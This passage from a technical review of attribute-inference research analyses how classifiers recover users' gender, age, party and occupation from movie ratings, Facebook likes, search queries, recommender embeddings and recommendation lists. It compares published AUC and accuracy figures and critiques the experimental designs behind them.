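The last two columns follow from the precision and recall that Strucks and colleagues report. Precision is the share of users labelled as men who are men, and recall is the share of men whom the classifier finds. For logistic regression, these were 0.84 and 0.83. A recall of 0.83 means that it found 3,595 of the 4,331 men. With a precision of 0.84, it must have labelled about 4,280 users as men, including 685 women. The other 1,024 of the 1,709 women were therefore labelled correctly. This gives an accuracy of 76%, which matches the one they report.

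The logistic regression misclassified four in ten women and about one in six men, because most of its training users were men, and its balanced accuracy was about 71%. Multinomial naive Bayes had the same AUC and nearly the same accuracy, but its error rates for women and men were about equal, so its balanced accuracy was about 76%.

Bernoulli naive Bayes ranked users fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77, but it labelled more than half of the men as women, and its accuracy of 58% was well below that of always guessing "male". This is probably because it double counts overlapping films, which pushes many users' probabilities far to one side of the cutoff. An attacker could recover much of the lost accuracy by moving the cutoff.

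BlurMe's precision and recall are not comparable with the 2019 figures, which are for men alone. BlurMe's recall for logistic regression was 0.80, the same as its accuracy. Recall equals accuracy when it is averaged over men and women in proportion to their numbers, so Weinsberg and colleagues probably reported that average.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Strucks and colleagues report a gap of about 4% between the AUCs. They note that the BlurMe paper did not specify every setting, and that they had to split the users into ten parts themselves.

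The split is unlikely to explain much of the 0.04 gap in AUC for logistic regression. Strucks reports that the AUC varied by about 0.02 between the ten test rounds. If the rounds varied independently, the average of all ten would vary by only about 0.006.

The scale of the ratings had a larger effect. When Strucks and colleagues divided all the ratings by five, so that they ran from 0 to 1, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 76% to 81%, slightly above BlurMe's. Dividing by five adds no information, but it affects training because Strucks used the software library scikit-learn, whose logistic regression by default penalises the sum of the squared weights. With ratings a fifth of the size, the weights must be five times as large to give the same prediction, which makes the penalty 25 times as large. Training therefore gives each rating less influence on the prediction. This probably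 helps because the classifier has 3,706 weights and only about 5,400 training users, so it can easily fit quirks of those users instead of differences between men and women.

Scaling cannot be the whole explanation, because Bernoulli naive Bayes turns every rating into a 1 whatever its size, and its AUC was also 0.04 lower in 2019. Some other unrecorded choice must account for that gap.

Bhagat and colleagues obtained a higher AUC with logistic regression on MovieLens 1M (0.865), as did Slokom and colleagues (0.87). Estimates for the same classifier and dataset therefore range from 0.81 to 0.87, depending on the setup. A new method that beats a badly tuned logistic regression by 0.05 may not beat a well-tuned one.

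### Results by attribute

Bhagat and colleagues tested several attributes in the same way, so the results can be compared. Besides their factor-based classifier, which uses only the scores, they ran three others on users' full rating histories. Their SVM was non-linear, so it could learn from combinations of items as well as from individual items. The table gives the AUCs.

| | MovieLens gender | MovieLens age | Flixster gender | Politics-and-TV gender | Politics-and-TV party |
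|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.865 | 0.906 | 0.861 | 0.756 | 0.778 |
| Non-linear SVM | 0.838 | 0.893 | Not tested | 0.613 | 0.737 |
| Multinomial naive Bayes | 0.810 | 0.817 | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.758 |
| Factor-based classifier | 0.827 | 0.825 | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.748 |

Logistic regression did best on all five tasks. Its AUC for gender was almost the same on Flixster, where most users were women, as on MovieLens, where most were men. The MovieLens result is therefore not limited to sites with a large male majority.

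Age was easier to infer than gender on MovieLens, even though the boundary between the two age groups, 18 to 35 and 36 to 65, separates people in their mid-thirties who may have grown up with the same films. The classifier predicts only which of the two groups a user belongs to, so an advertiser could not use it to distinguish a 20-year-old from a 33-year-old. Its AUC is also not comparable with results for three or seven age groups, where there are more possible wrong answers.

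The differences in AUC between attributes in Politics-and-TV are too small to rank them. With 992 users, an AUC of about 0.76 has a standard error (the typical error due to the choice of users) of about 0.016. The gap of 0.022 between party and gender could therefore be due to chance, as could the gap of 0.003 between logistic regression and multinomial naive Bayes on gender. The non-linear SVM's AUC of 0.613 on gender is too low to be explained by chance. A flexible classifier trained on few examples tends to fit accidental patterns.

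### Facebook likes and search queries

Researchers have also inferred gender and age from other records of behaviour. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found 327 studies that inferred demographic attributes from digital traces, and gender and age were among the most studied.

Facebook likes carry no score, so they resemble implicit feedback. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the likes of more than 58,000 volunteers, who also supplied detailed profiles and took psychological tests. They condensed the table of users and likes into a smaller set of numbers per user, then applied logistic regression to yes-or-no traits and linear regression to numerical ones. The predictable traits included gender and age. Their model distinguished Democrats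 from Republicans in 85% of cases, compared with an AUC of 0.778 for the 50 television shows. Likes can cover any subject, including politics, so the higher figure is not surprising.

In *Inferring the Demographics of Search Users* (2013), Bi, Shokouhi and colleagues applied a model trained on one service to the users of another, as an attacker without labels from the target site would have to do. They trained it on the Facebook likes of 457,000 US users and tested it on 3.3 million people who had searched with Microsoft's Bing while signed in, over two weeks in October 2012. The gender and age labels came from Facebook profiles for training and from Microsoft accounts for testing.

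Likes and search queries have little text in common. Only 5.3% matched exactly, so Bi and colleagues translated both into topics:

1. They typed the title of each liked page into the search engine as a query.
2. A program sorted each of the top ten results into up to three of 219 topics, such as "Sports/Soccer" or "Computers/Software".
3. They added up the topics for each Facebook user and divided by the total, which gave the share of each topic in that person's interests.
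4. They did the same with the queries of each Bing user.

The two sets of users also differed in gender and age. Of the Facebook users, 37% were men and 49% were aged 19 to 24, compared with 53% and 11% of the Bing users. Bi and colleagues estimated from the Facebook data how often each demographic group is interested in each topic, then used Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with the demographic mix of search users. The method assumes that women, for example, have the same interests when they search as when they click "like".

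| | AUC on other Facebook users | AUC on Bing users |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.836 | 0.803 |
| Age, average over five groups | 0.771 | 0.735 |

Moving to another service lowered AUC by about 0.03 to 0.04. This is good evidence that an attacker does not need labelled users from the target service. But the evidence is indirect for ratings, because topics such as sport and jewellery exist on every service, whereas the weights of a classifier trained on films apply only to those films.

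### Neural classifiers

Neural networks have shown only small published gains over logistic regression on raw ratings, although they can learn from combinations of ratings. For instance, a network can learn that rating a war film suggests the user is a man unless the user has also rated several romances. Logistic regression can only add up the evidence from each film.

Strucks and colleagues cite a deep learning system by Liu, Qu, Chen and Mahmud that inferred gender with 82% accuracy in 2019, two points above BlurMe's logistic regression. Strucks and colleagues considered the gap small enough to keep using logistic regression in their own experiments. Dividing the ratings by five had changed their accuracy by more than twice that gap.

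Feng and colleagues write that later studies improved on logistic regression by using multilayer perceptrons (basic neural networks), but they do not say by how much. In their own 2025 experiments, the attacker is such a network. Its input is the user embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a trained recommender represents its users, rather than the ratings themselves. On MovieLens 1M, it reached a balanced accuracy of up to 75% for gender and 62% for three age groups, where guessing would score 50% and 33%. The gender result is about the same as the 76% calculated from the 2019 results for multinomial naive Bayes on raw ratings. This gives no sign that the neural network is the better classifier, but the inputs differ, so the comparison cannot settle which one is.

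More recent studies have tended to change what the attacker can see. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026), for example, gives the attacker only a list of recommended films and leaves a systematic comparison with ordinary classifiers for future work. The best-supported estimate is therefore that neural classifiers are about two percentage points more accurate than logistic regression on the same ratings, and differences in set-up could explain part of that gain.

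One reason may be that MovieLens 1M has only 6,040 labelled users, which is few for a network that has to learn how thousands of films interact. A service with millions of labelled users could train a network on far more data, so these experiments do not set an upper limit on what it could infer.

### What the datasets leave open

The users in MovieLens 1M joined the site in 2000, and the dataset has no films released since then, so a classifier trained on it has no weights for later films. An attacker today would have to train on newer ratings, and the old data cannot show whether men's and women's choices have become more or less alike. The Bing logs are from 2012. These studies establish that the attack worked on data from their time, but their exact scores may not carry over to a current streaming service.

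MovieLens 1M and the Flixster data used to compute the AUCs also exclude users with fewer than 20 ratings. Accuracy is lower for users with few ratings, so the AUC of 0.861 does not apply to the typical Flixster user, who had rated far fewer films.

Some of the users' unchecked labels will be false, which can make an attack look less accurate than it is. Suppose a classifier infers gender correctly for 85% of users, and 5% of users entered the wrong gender, independently of the classifier's errors. Its measured accuracy would be 81.5%, because correct inferences about users with false labels would count as errors. False labels could also make an attack look more accurate than it is, if people who enter a false gender also rate films to match it. The classifier would then be counted as correct when it inferred the false gender.

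Shared accounts cause a related problem. A couple or a family may rate films under one login, while the dataset holds only the gender and age of the person who filled in the form. None of these datasets marks shared accounts, so researchers cannot separate them out. The problem is probably greater for household video services than for a site such as MovieLens, which people join to get recommendations for themselves.

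Finally, cross-validation trains the attacker on people from the same site as the targets. This helps the attacker partly because the mix of men and women can differ between sites. MovieLens has about 2.5 men for every woman, whereas the frequent Flixster raters include 1.7 women for every man. Even if men's and women's tastes were identical on the two sites, a logistic regression trained on MovieLens would overestimate the odds that a frequent Flixster rater is male by a factor of about 4.3. A user with a 50% chance of being a man would be given a probability of 81%. This error does not affect the AUC. An attacker who knows the share of men on the target site can correct for it by dividing the odds by 4.3, but there is no such simple correction if the two sites' users also differ in their tastes.

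## Experiments on what makes an attribute easy or hard to recover

Bhagat and colleagues obtained AUCs from 0.756 to 0.906 with the same logistic regression, depending on the attribute and the dataset. Those tasks differ in several ways, including the length of the profiles and how far the groups' tastes diverge, so the scores alone are not enough to tell why one attribute is easier to infer than another. Strucks ran most of the experiments that change one factor at a time, inferring gender on MovieLens 1M, mainly with logistic regression.

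### Number of ratings

To find out how many ratings an attacker needs, Strucks kept only a limited number of randomly chosen ratings per user and retrained the classifier. The table gives the average AUC over ten random draws. The last column is calculated from the measured AUC at 20 ratings, assuming that every rating adds independent evidence of the same strength, so that the separation between men and women grows with the square root of the number of ratings.

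| Most ratings kept per user | Measured AUC | AUC if ratings were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| All | 0.81 | |

A single random rating reveals almost nothing. The evidence builds up about as fast as the square-root rule predicts for the first 20 ratings, and much more slowly after that. One likely reason for the slowdown is overlap between films.

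The other reason is the design of the test. Every MovieLens user has rated at least 20 films, so a limit of 20 leaves everyone with exactly 20 ratings. A limit of 100 changes nothing for users with fewer than 100 ratings, who make up roughly half of all users according to Bhagat and colleagues. Strucks concludes that ratings beyond the 200th add little. This is true for the site as a whole, but mainly because most users have 200 ratings or fewer. Strucks would have had to test heavy users separately to learn what the 300th rating reveals about them.

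An attacker could also get higher AUCs on short profiles than Strucks did. Strucks shortened the training profiles along with the test profiles, so with one rating per user the classifier learned from only about 5,400 ratings. An attacker who holds the full profiles of labelled users could draw many different short profiles from each and train on all of them.

Attackers can also improve their inferences by choosing which ratings to collect. Sun, Li and Zha (2017), in *Inferring Private Demographics of New Users in Recommender Systems*, built a sign-up questionnaire from a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. To choose each question, their program tries every film, splitting the training users into those who liked it, disliked it or never rated it. It picks the film whose split best predicts both the users' other ratings and their gender or age. Unlike the simulated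 questionnaire of Bhagat and colleagues, the tree can include films that the user has not rated, and an answer of "unknown" has its own branch.

On MovieLens, the first question in both printed examples is about *Terminator 2*. One user had not rated that film but liked *Sense and Sensibility* and *Groundhog Day*, and the program predicted "female". The other liked *Terminator 2* and *Independence Day* and disliked *Peter Pan*, and the program predicted "male".

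Sun and colleagues report 64% accuracy for gender after three questions and 69% after ten, and compare this with the 80% that BlurMe reached from full histories. If these were ordinary accuracies, both would be worse than always guessing "male", which is right for 71.7% of MovieLens users. Elsewhere they use "prediction accuracy" to mean the F-score, which combines precision and recall, so the 64% and 69% are probably F-scores and not comparable with the 80%. They can still be compared with each other, and they suggest that three answers reveal most of what ten would.

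### Number of labelled users

The attacker also needs enough labelled users to learn from. On Flixster, Strucks obtained an AUC of 0.67 for gender with only 400 users, Slokom and colleagues 0.87 with 2,372, and Bhagat and colleagues 0.861 with 26,000. The improvement seems to level off at a few thousand users, which is few for a commercial service.

However, these three samples also differ in profile length. Strucks drew users at random from the full dataset, where the average user has 16 ratings. Slokom and colleagues kept only users with at least 15 ratings, and their users average 156. Some of the gain from 0.67 to 0.87 must therefore come from longer profiles.

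*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* reports a cleaner test that varied only the share of users whose attributes the attacker knows, although its input was recommendation lists instead of ratings. Raising that share from 10% to 90% improved accuracy only from 73.5% to 73.9% for gender, but from 35.1% to 41.2% for seven age groups. Attributes with more groups need more labelled users, because each group has fewer examples when the same users are divided among more groups.

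### Which films users rated and what scores they gave

Strucks next replaced every rating in the matrix with a 1, leaving only the record of which films each user rated. The AUC stayed at 0.81. Strucks concludes that the exact ratings are irrelevant, and reports that Weinsberg and colleagues saw the same effect.

That conclusion is too strong. Replacing ratings with 1 also makes the numbers smaller, much as dividing them by five does, and dividing by five alone improved Strucks's logistic regression. A gain from the smaller numbers may have hidden a loss from discarding the scores. A fair test would compare the 1s with rescaled ratings, but Strucks reports an AUC for one and an accuracy for the other.

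Second, the scores are informative by themselves. The factor-based classifier, which uses only the scores, had an AUC of 0.827 for gender on MovieLens, about the same as using only which films a user rated. The two probably contain much of the same information, because people tend to rate the kinds of film they like.

The result for choices is more worrying for privacy, because a service can infer gender from what people watch or play even if it records no ratings. Slokom and colleagues tested this on LastFM data listing the artists each of 884 users had listened to, and obtained an AUC of 0.77.

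The factor-based classifier ignores users' choices, which may also explain why it does worse than logistic regression when both have users' full histories. The difference in AUC is largest for gender on Flixster, where the factor-based classifier scores 0.650 and logistic regression 0.861. On MovieLens, the difference is 0.08 for age and 0.04 for gender.

This explanation is an inference that Bhagat and colleagues did not test. Users in their Flixster data have rated only about 2% of the films, compared with 4.5% on MovieLens, so a user's choice of films may carry more information on Flixster, which fits the explanation. The evidence from Politics-and-TV is mixed. Its users have rated 60% of the shows, which leaves less room for choice. The difference is only 0.03 for party, but it is 0.07 for gender, nearly as large as for age on MovieLens.

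Another possible explanation is that Flixster scores are noisier, which would hurt a classifier that relies on them. Bhagat and colleagues tuned λ, the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of users' tastes, separately for each task, and the best value was 200 on Flixster and 10 on Politics-and-TV. Running logistic regression on Flixster with every rating replaced by 1 would help separate the two explanations. If what matters is which items users choose to rate, the AUC should stay near 0.86.

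### How many films carry the signal

If a few films revealed users' gender, people could hide it by leaving those films unrated. Strucks looked for such films by comparing men's and women's average ratings of each film with a t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is larger than chance would produce. Because thousands of tests produce many false alarms, Strucks divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, and 76 films still showed a significant difference.

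| Films used | Number of films | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,706 | 0.81 |
| Films that passed the test | 76 | 0.80 |
| Films that failed the test | 3,211 | 0.79 |

The remaining 419 films had too few ratings from one gender to test, so Strucks left them out of both subsets.

An attacker who has ratings for only these 76 films, 2% of the catalogue, therefore does almost as well as one who has ratings for every film, and so does an attacker who has ratings for only the other films. The 76 films are probably popular, because a t-test detects a small difference more easily when many people have rated the film. The other films show weaker differences, but there are enough of them to make up for it, so a user who left all 76 films unrated would gain very little protection.

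If the two subsets carried independent evidence, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.88, but the full matrix gives 0.81. Part of the shortfall arises because both subsets reflect the same underlying tastes. The classifier probably accounts for another part. Slokom and colleagues reached 0.87 on the same dataset with rescaled ratings and tuned settings, and Strucks obtained a higher AUC from a small share of the films (about 0.83) than from all of them. Strucks's logistic regression apparently picks up noise from films that add little to the prediction.

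The AUC of 0.83 came from a second way of ranking films. Strucks trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and scored each film by how much it helped the trees separate men from women. The five highest-scoring films were *Sense and Sensibility*, *Terminator 2*, *Gone with the Wind*, *Dirty Dancing* and *My Fair Lady*, two of which also appear in the questionnaires of Sun and colleagues. The scores had a long tail, but even the 1,000 lowest-scoring films gave an AUC of about 0.60.

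Strucks does not describe using a separate group of users to select the films. If the test users influenced the selection, the AUCs for the selected films are slightly too high.

Ranking films by their logistic regression weights gives a very different list from ranking them by random forest score, and the two top 100s have only four titles in common. The films whose weights point most strongly to "female" include *Steel Magnolias*, *Carrie* and *Kiss the Girls*, and those that point most strongly to "male" include *Grand Hotel*, *Godzilla* and the romantic comedy *Simply Irresistible*.

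A film's weight measures what the film adds once the classifier has accounted for all the others, so the weight can differ greatly from the film's overall appeal to men or women. Weights for films with few ratings are also unreliable. The list is therefore a poor guide to what men and women like, or to which ratings a user should delete.

### Genres

Strucks also tested whether the attacker needs to know the individual films. MovieLens assigns each film to one or more of 18 genres, so Strucks replaced each profile with the number of films the user had rated in each genre. Logistic regression on these counts had an AUC of 0.80.

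The counts work because men and women divide their ratings differently among genres. Men gave a larger share of their ratings to action, adventure, crime, horror, science fiction, thrillers, war films and westerns, and women gave a larger share to children's films, comedies, dramas and musicals. The counts also reflect how active a user is, which may help the classifier a little, since men on MovieLens rated about 173 films on average and women about 146. Roy and colleagues later added measures of genre preference to the rating matrix as inputs for a classifier.

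An attacker with coarse data, such as each user's favourite genres, can rank users by gender almost as well as one who has every title. Genre weights, unlike weights for individual films, also apply to films released later.

Strucks then counted the films in each genre that a user had *not* rated, and got the same AUC (0.80), precision (0.77) and recall (0.96) as before. Strucks takes this to mean that not rating a genre provides as much information as rating it. But the two counts always add up to the number of films in the genre, so the matching scores are not a separate finding. Logistic regression can make the same predictions from either set of counts by reversing the signs of its weights and shifting its constant.

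Counting only the films to which a user gave a particular score is more informative.

| Films counted in each genre | AUC | Ratings of this kind in MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 0.60 | 56,174 |
| Two stars | 0.67 | 107,557 |
| Three stars | 0.73 | 261,197 |
| Four stars | 0.78 | 348,971 |
| Five stars | 0.78 | 226,310 |

The AUC mostly rises with the number of ratings, as expected if each rating is a small piece of evidence. The exception is that five-star ratings give a higher AUC than the more numerous three-star ratings, so a film someone loved reveals more about them than a film they found average. This is further evidence against the conclusion that scores do not matter.

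### How far the groups differ

An attribute is easier to infer when the groups it defines rate items more differently. Bhagat and colleagues plotted the type biases of the 20% of items with the largest biases in each task. The factor-based classifier, which relies on these biases, had an AUC of 0.827 for gender on MovieLens, where the biases were largest, and 0.683 for gender on Politics-and-TV, where they were smallest.

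However, the size of the biases alone does not predict the classifier's success. The classifier did even worse on Flixster gender, at 0.650, although the biases there were larger than for gender on Politics-and-TV. In the type-bias model, the evidence in a rating depends on the gap between the groups relative to the noise, so a large gap can provide little evidence if the ratings are noisy.

How easily an attribute can be recovered also depends on whether people have rated the revealing items, as party affiliation shows. The biases for party were not especially large, yet the MaxGap questionnaire worked well. Bhagat and colleagues explain that most users had rated the few shows that divide the parties. They cite 2012 research by Calmon and Fawaz, who identified five television shows that "immediately reveal" a user's political views. That phrase overstates how much an attacker can learn,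 at least on this dataset, because even with all 50 shows the best AUC for party was 0.778, lower than for gender on either film dataset.

A film that helps reveal a user's gender or age is less useful to an attacker if few people have rated it. The typical MovieLens user has rated fewer than 100 of the 3,706 films, so the attacker cannot count on a user having rated any particular one. The inference then has to rely on many weak clues, as it did when Strucks removed the 76 films.

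On the dating site LibimSeTi, men and women rate mostly different profiles, so an attacker needs few labelled users to infer gender. Strucks obtained an AUC of 0.99 for gender there with only 400 users, compared with 0.67 on Flixster with the same number.

### Comparing gender, age, party and occupation

Age appears much easier to infer than gender on MovieLens, but how much easier depends on the measure. The 2013 version of the study by Bhagat and colleagues gives accuracies for logistic regression on full rating histories. The table compares them with the majority baseline and adds the share of the baseline's errors that the classifier removed.

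| Task | Majority baseline | Accuracy | Share of baseline errors removed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens age, two groups | 57% | 82.7% | 60% | 0.906 |
| Flixster gender | 63% | 78.9% | 43% | 0.861 |
| MovieLens gender | 72% | 80.4% | 31% | 0.865 |
| Politics-and-TV party | 62% | 70.7% | 24% | 0.778 |
| Politics-and-TV gender | 64% | 70.5% | 17% | 0.756 |

On MovieLens, the classifier's accuracy for age and gender differs by only two points, but its gain over the baseline is 26 points for age and 9 for gender. Comparing gains is not quite fair either, because the male majority leaves less room for improvement on gender. The two gender tasks on film ratings show this effect clearly, with almost equal AUCs but very different gains over the baseline. AUC avoids this problem and is 0.04 higher for age than for gender, which is a real but moderate advantage.

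The advantage of age over gender also depends on dividing age into only two groups. With the five age groups that Bi and colleagues used for Facebook users, the average AUC was lower for age than for gender. A middle group is hard to separate because the groups on either side probably have tastes similar to its own.

Accuracy on an attribute with several categories should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the largest one. Of the 6,040 users in MovieLens 1M, 2,096 are in the largest of the seven age groups, 25 to 34, and 759 are in the largest of the 21 occupations, college or graduate student. The table compares the best accuracies in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* with these baselines.

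| Attribute | Possible values | Majority baseline | Best accuracy from recommendation lists | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 71.7% | 76.4% | 17% |
| Age | 7 | 34.7% | 46.5% | 18% |
| Occupation | 21 | 12.6% | 21.4% | 10% |

Relative to guessing, the 46.5% accuracy for age is about as good as the 76.4% for gender. Occupation is harder to infer, partly because some occupations have few examples (the dataset includes only 17 farmers), and probably also because an occupation such as "executive" is less closely related to someone's taste in films than age or gender is.

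These results come from recommendation lists, while the 82.7% for two age groups comes from full rating histories, so comparing them does not show how much harder finer age groups are to infer. Measuring that would require an experiment that varies the number of groups and keeps the input the same.

Accuracy is also a crude measure when some groups are tiny, because a classifier can ignore them and still score almost as well. For this reason, *Gender In Gender Out* uses the macro-averaged F-score, which computes an F-score for each group and then averages them with equal weight. Always guessing the largest group would score about 0.42 for gender on MovieLens, 0.07 for the seven age groups and 0.01 for the 21 occupations. Because these baselines differ so much, the paper compares each result with the baseline for the same attribute.

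Another option is to predict age as a number, which Sun and colleagues did for Flixster and Book-Crossing, measuring the average error in years. On Flixster, their best method had an average error of about 5 years after five questions. The average Flixster user was 24, so if most users were close to that age, guessing the same age for everyone would also give a small error, but Sun and colleagues do not report that error. Their weakest method, which asked about the films with the highest average ratings, had an average error of at most about 5.4 years, so choosing better questions reduced the error by less than half a year.

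On Book-Crossing the error was about 9.3 years. Sun and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, since the average user had rated only about 0.2% of the books. But the average user was 35, and the ages may have been more spread out, which would increase the error regardless of density. The errors are closer as a percentage of the user's age, at 22% to 25% on Flixster and about 29% on Book-Crossing.

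### Why films might reveal age

Films' release dates may explain the high AUC for age. People see many films when they first come out, often in their teens and twenties, so the release dates in a profile hint at when the user was young. Someone who was 18 in 1977 was 41 when MovieLens collected these ratings in 2000. Release dates give no similar clue to gender, because men and women of the same age were young in the same years.

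Bhagat and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to train an age classifier on films from a single year, which removes differences in release date and leaves only differences in taste. If the AUC fell sharply, release dates would account for much of the result. Another test would be to replace each profile with counts of films per decade, as Strucks did with genres.

If the explanation is right, age classifiers go out of date predictably, because they learn which generation a user belongs to, and a generation moves into the next age group about every ten years. A classifier trained in 2000 would classify a 45-year-old in 2010 as being in their mid-thirties. The attacker would have to keep collecting new labels or correct for the years that have passed.

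### Which users the classifier gets wrong

Strucks's precision and recall, evidently for men, give the share of men and women that each version of the experiment classified correctly.

| Data given to the classifier | AUC | Men correct | Women correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random rating per user | 0.54 | 89% | 21% | 70% |
| Up to 5 ratings | 0.61 | 80% | 39% | 69% |
| Up to 20 ratings | 0.69 | 80% | 52% | 72% |
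| Up to 100 ratings | 0.78 | 84% | 59% | 77% |
| Up to 200 ratings | 0.80 | 84% | 62% | 78% |
| 76 films only | 0.80 | 84% | 62% | 78% |
| Genre counts | 0.80 | 96% | 27% | 77% |

The figures for women are accurate to about two percentage points, because Strucks rounds precision and recall to two decimals.

The classifier mislabels women far more often than men, and the gap is widest when it has few ratings. This happens because most users in the training data are men, so a woman's ratings have to outweigh the prior odds before the classifier labels her female. With one rating they rarely do, and the classifier labels 86% of all users male. Only about 43% of the users it labels female are women.

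For users with short profiles, these accuracies are no better than the 71.7% from always guessing "male". With 20 ratings per user, the predictions help an attacker only to rank users, for example to find the thousand most likely to be women.

A classifier using genre counts has the same AUC as one using the 76 films, and nearly the same accuracy, but it identifies fewer than half as many women. Since the AUC is the same, the genre counts separate women from men equally well overall. The gap comes from the default cutoff of 50%, which an attacker could change. In the 2019 re-implementation, multinomial naive Bayes had about the same error rate for men and women, so a higher error rate for women is not inevitable.

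Women on MovieLens are therefore safer than men only against a careless attacker. The wrong guesses that protect them also put them at a disadvantage, since a service that acts on these guesses would treat many women as men, for example when choosing which advertisements to show them.

By the same reasoning, most of the misclassified users on a site with a female majority would be men. Flixster's frequent raters would be a good test, but Slokom and colleagues and Bhagat and colleagues report only combined scores for men and women in that group. Strucks does not break down the errors by age or by how unusual a user's tastes are. A woman who mostly rates action films is presumably among the hardest users to classify, because her ratings resemble those of a typical man, and a longer profile could increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

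## Experiments on recommendation lists and learned user representations

Most of the attackers described so far have the targets' ratings. The two kinds that don't have them use either the user embeddings inside a trained recommender or the list of items it recommends to a user. Either kind can succeed only if the recommender preserves some information about gender or age when it condenses the ratings.

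### Attacks on user embeddings

In an early experiment, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, trained a recommender on MovieLens 1M without any demographic data, using a standard method called Bayesian Personalized Ranking. As in matrix factorization, a film's score for a user is the product of two short lists of numbers, one for the user and one for the film. The numbers start out random. The program repeatedly picks a user, a film they have rated and one they have not, and adjusts the numbers so that the rated film scores higher. Users with similar histories end up with similar numbers.

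The attacker then trains a classifier on the embeddings of users whose gender or age they know and applies it to everyone else's embeddings, as in attacks on rating profiles.

Resheff and colleagues tried embeddings of three lengths. The last column gives the share of users whose top ten suggestions included a held-out film.

| Numbers per user | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy, seven groups | Held-out film in top ten |
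|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 71.7% | 34.7% | |
| 10 | 77.0% | 41.3% | 3.05% |
| 20 | 77.6% | 44.2% | 3.00% |
| 50 | 77.8% | 44.9% | 2.65% |

The best attack made 22% fewer errors than the baseline for gender and 16% fewer for age. Logistic regression on full rating histories made 31% fewer errors for gender, so 50 numbers per user retain much of the gender information in 3,706 columns of ratings. Longer embeddings helped the attacker without improving the recommendations. The drop in the last column amounts to about 24 users, which could be chance.

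Resheff and colleagues also argue that the leak is unavoidable. Let v be whether a user watches a film, v̂ the recommender's prediction of v, and d an attribute such as gender. H(v) is the uncertainty about v, measured in bits, and H(v|d) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows d. I(a; b) is the number of bits that a reveals about b. Their theorem is:

if I(v; v̂) > H(v|d), then I(v̂; d) > 0

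To see why, suppose the predictions revealed nothing about gender. An observer who knew both the prediction and the user's gender would then learn at least I(v; v̂) + I(v; d) bits about v. This is impossible, because the condition makes that sum larger than H(v), the most anyone can learn about v. The recommender computes its predictions from the embedding, so the embedding reveals at least as much about gender as the predictions do.

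However, this condition is very hard to meet. If 30% of women and 15% of men watch a film, in a population with equal numbers of each, H(v) is 0.769 bits and H(v|d) is 0.746 bits, so the theorem applies only if the predictions remove 97% of the uncertainty about who watches the film. Real recommenders remove far less. The claim that any meaningful recommender leaks therefore depends on the experiments, not the theorem.

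Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, measured the attack with more classifiers and datasets, as a baseline for removing attributes from embeddings. They represented each user with an embedding of 32 numbers, trained the attacker on 80% of the users and tested it on the rest. The table shows their results on MovieLens 1M for a neural version of matrix factorization, before any defence. The age groups are under 35, 35 to 45, and over 45.

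| Attacker's classifier | Gender, balanced accuracy | Age, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50% | 33% |
| Decision tree | 62.7% | 46.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| SVM | 75.8% | 60.8% |
| Two-layer neural network | 76.0% | 60.6% |

An attacker can try several classifiers and keep the best, so the bottom two rows are the ones that matter for privacy. The low end of each range comes from a badly chosen attack. The 76% for gender equals the balanced accuracy calculated earlier for multinomial naive Bayes on raw ratings. For age, the neural network's plain accuracy was 72%, compared with a majority baseline of 57%.

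The attack also worked with another type of recommender and on other datasets. With LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, it scored 72% for gender and 59% for age on MovieLens 1M. With matrix factorization on MovieLens 100K, an older dataset with 943 users, it scored 69% and 53%. Among 19,972 users of a music dataset, the neural network identified gender with 69% balanced accuracy and country, in eight groups, with 43%, where guessing would score 12.5%. On data from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, it reached 82% for a two-valued attribute whose meaning the publishers had concealed, so an attacker who holds labels can evidently recover an attribute without knowing what it means.

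### Who can get the embeddings

This attacker needs inside access to the system, which an employee, a thief or a business partner could have. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) reports that companies frequently share user and item embeddings with outside service providers, partly because people assume that unreadable numbers protect privacy. Its experiments attacked item embeddings that language models had made from film and book descriptions. When the embeddings were built from title and description, an attacker who knew only the titles ranked the right film first among 1,000 almost every time. The attack identified films, not users' attributes, but it undermines the assumption that unreadable embeddings are private.

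The attacker also needs labels for users of the same trained model. The numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning, and retraining the recommender from a different random start gives different numbers but much the same recommendations. A classifier trained on one company's embeddings therefore won't work on another's.

Some recommenders use a network to compute a list of numbers representing each user from that user's interaction record, instead of storing the list. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) studies a recommender of this kind. It tests whether the numbers leak protected attributes by training an attacker network on them once the recommender is finished. A service with such a recommender could apply the attack to a new user after only a few interactions.

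### Attacks on recommendation lists

Recommendation lists are easier to obtain than embeddings because users post them online and other people can see them on a screen. Resheff and colleagues left it to later research to test whether the lists reveal users' gender and age, but expected that such a leak would matter much more in practice than one from embeddings.

*Gender In Gender Out*, by Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson, tested an attacker who has only the lists and some labelled users. They trained a recommender on MovieLens 1M without user attributes, took its top 50 films for each user, and applied logistic regression to the lists. They report F-scores and compare them with the scores from always guessing the largest group. The third column gives a different baseline, calculated for this report from the dataset's counts. It is the approximate score from guessing at random in proportion to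 the size of each group.

| Attribute | Always the largest group | Random, in proportion | Logistic regression on lists |
|---|---|---|---|
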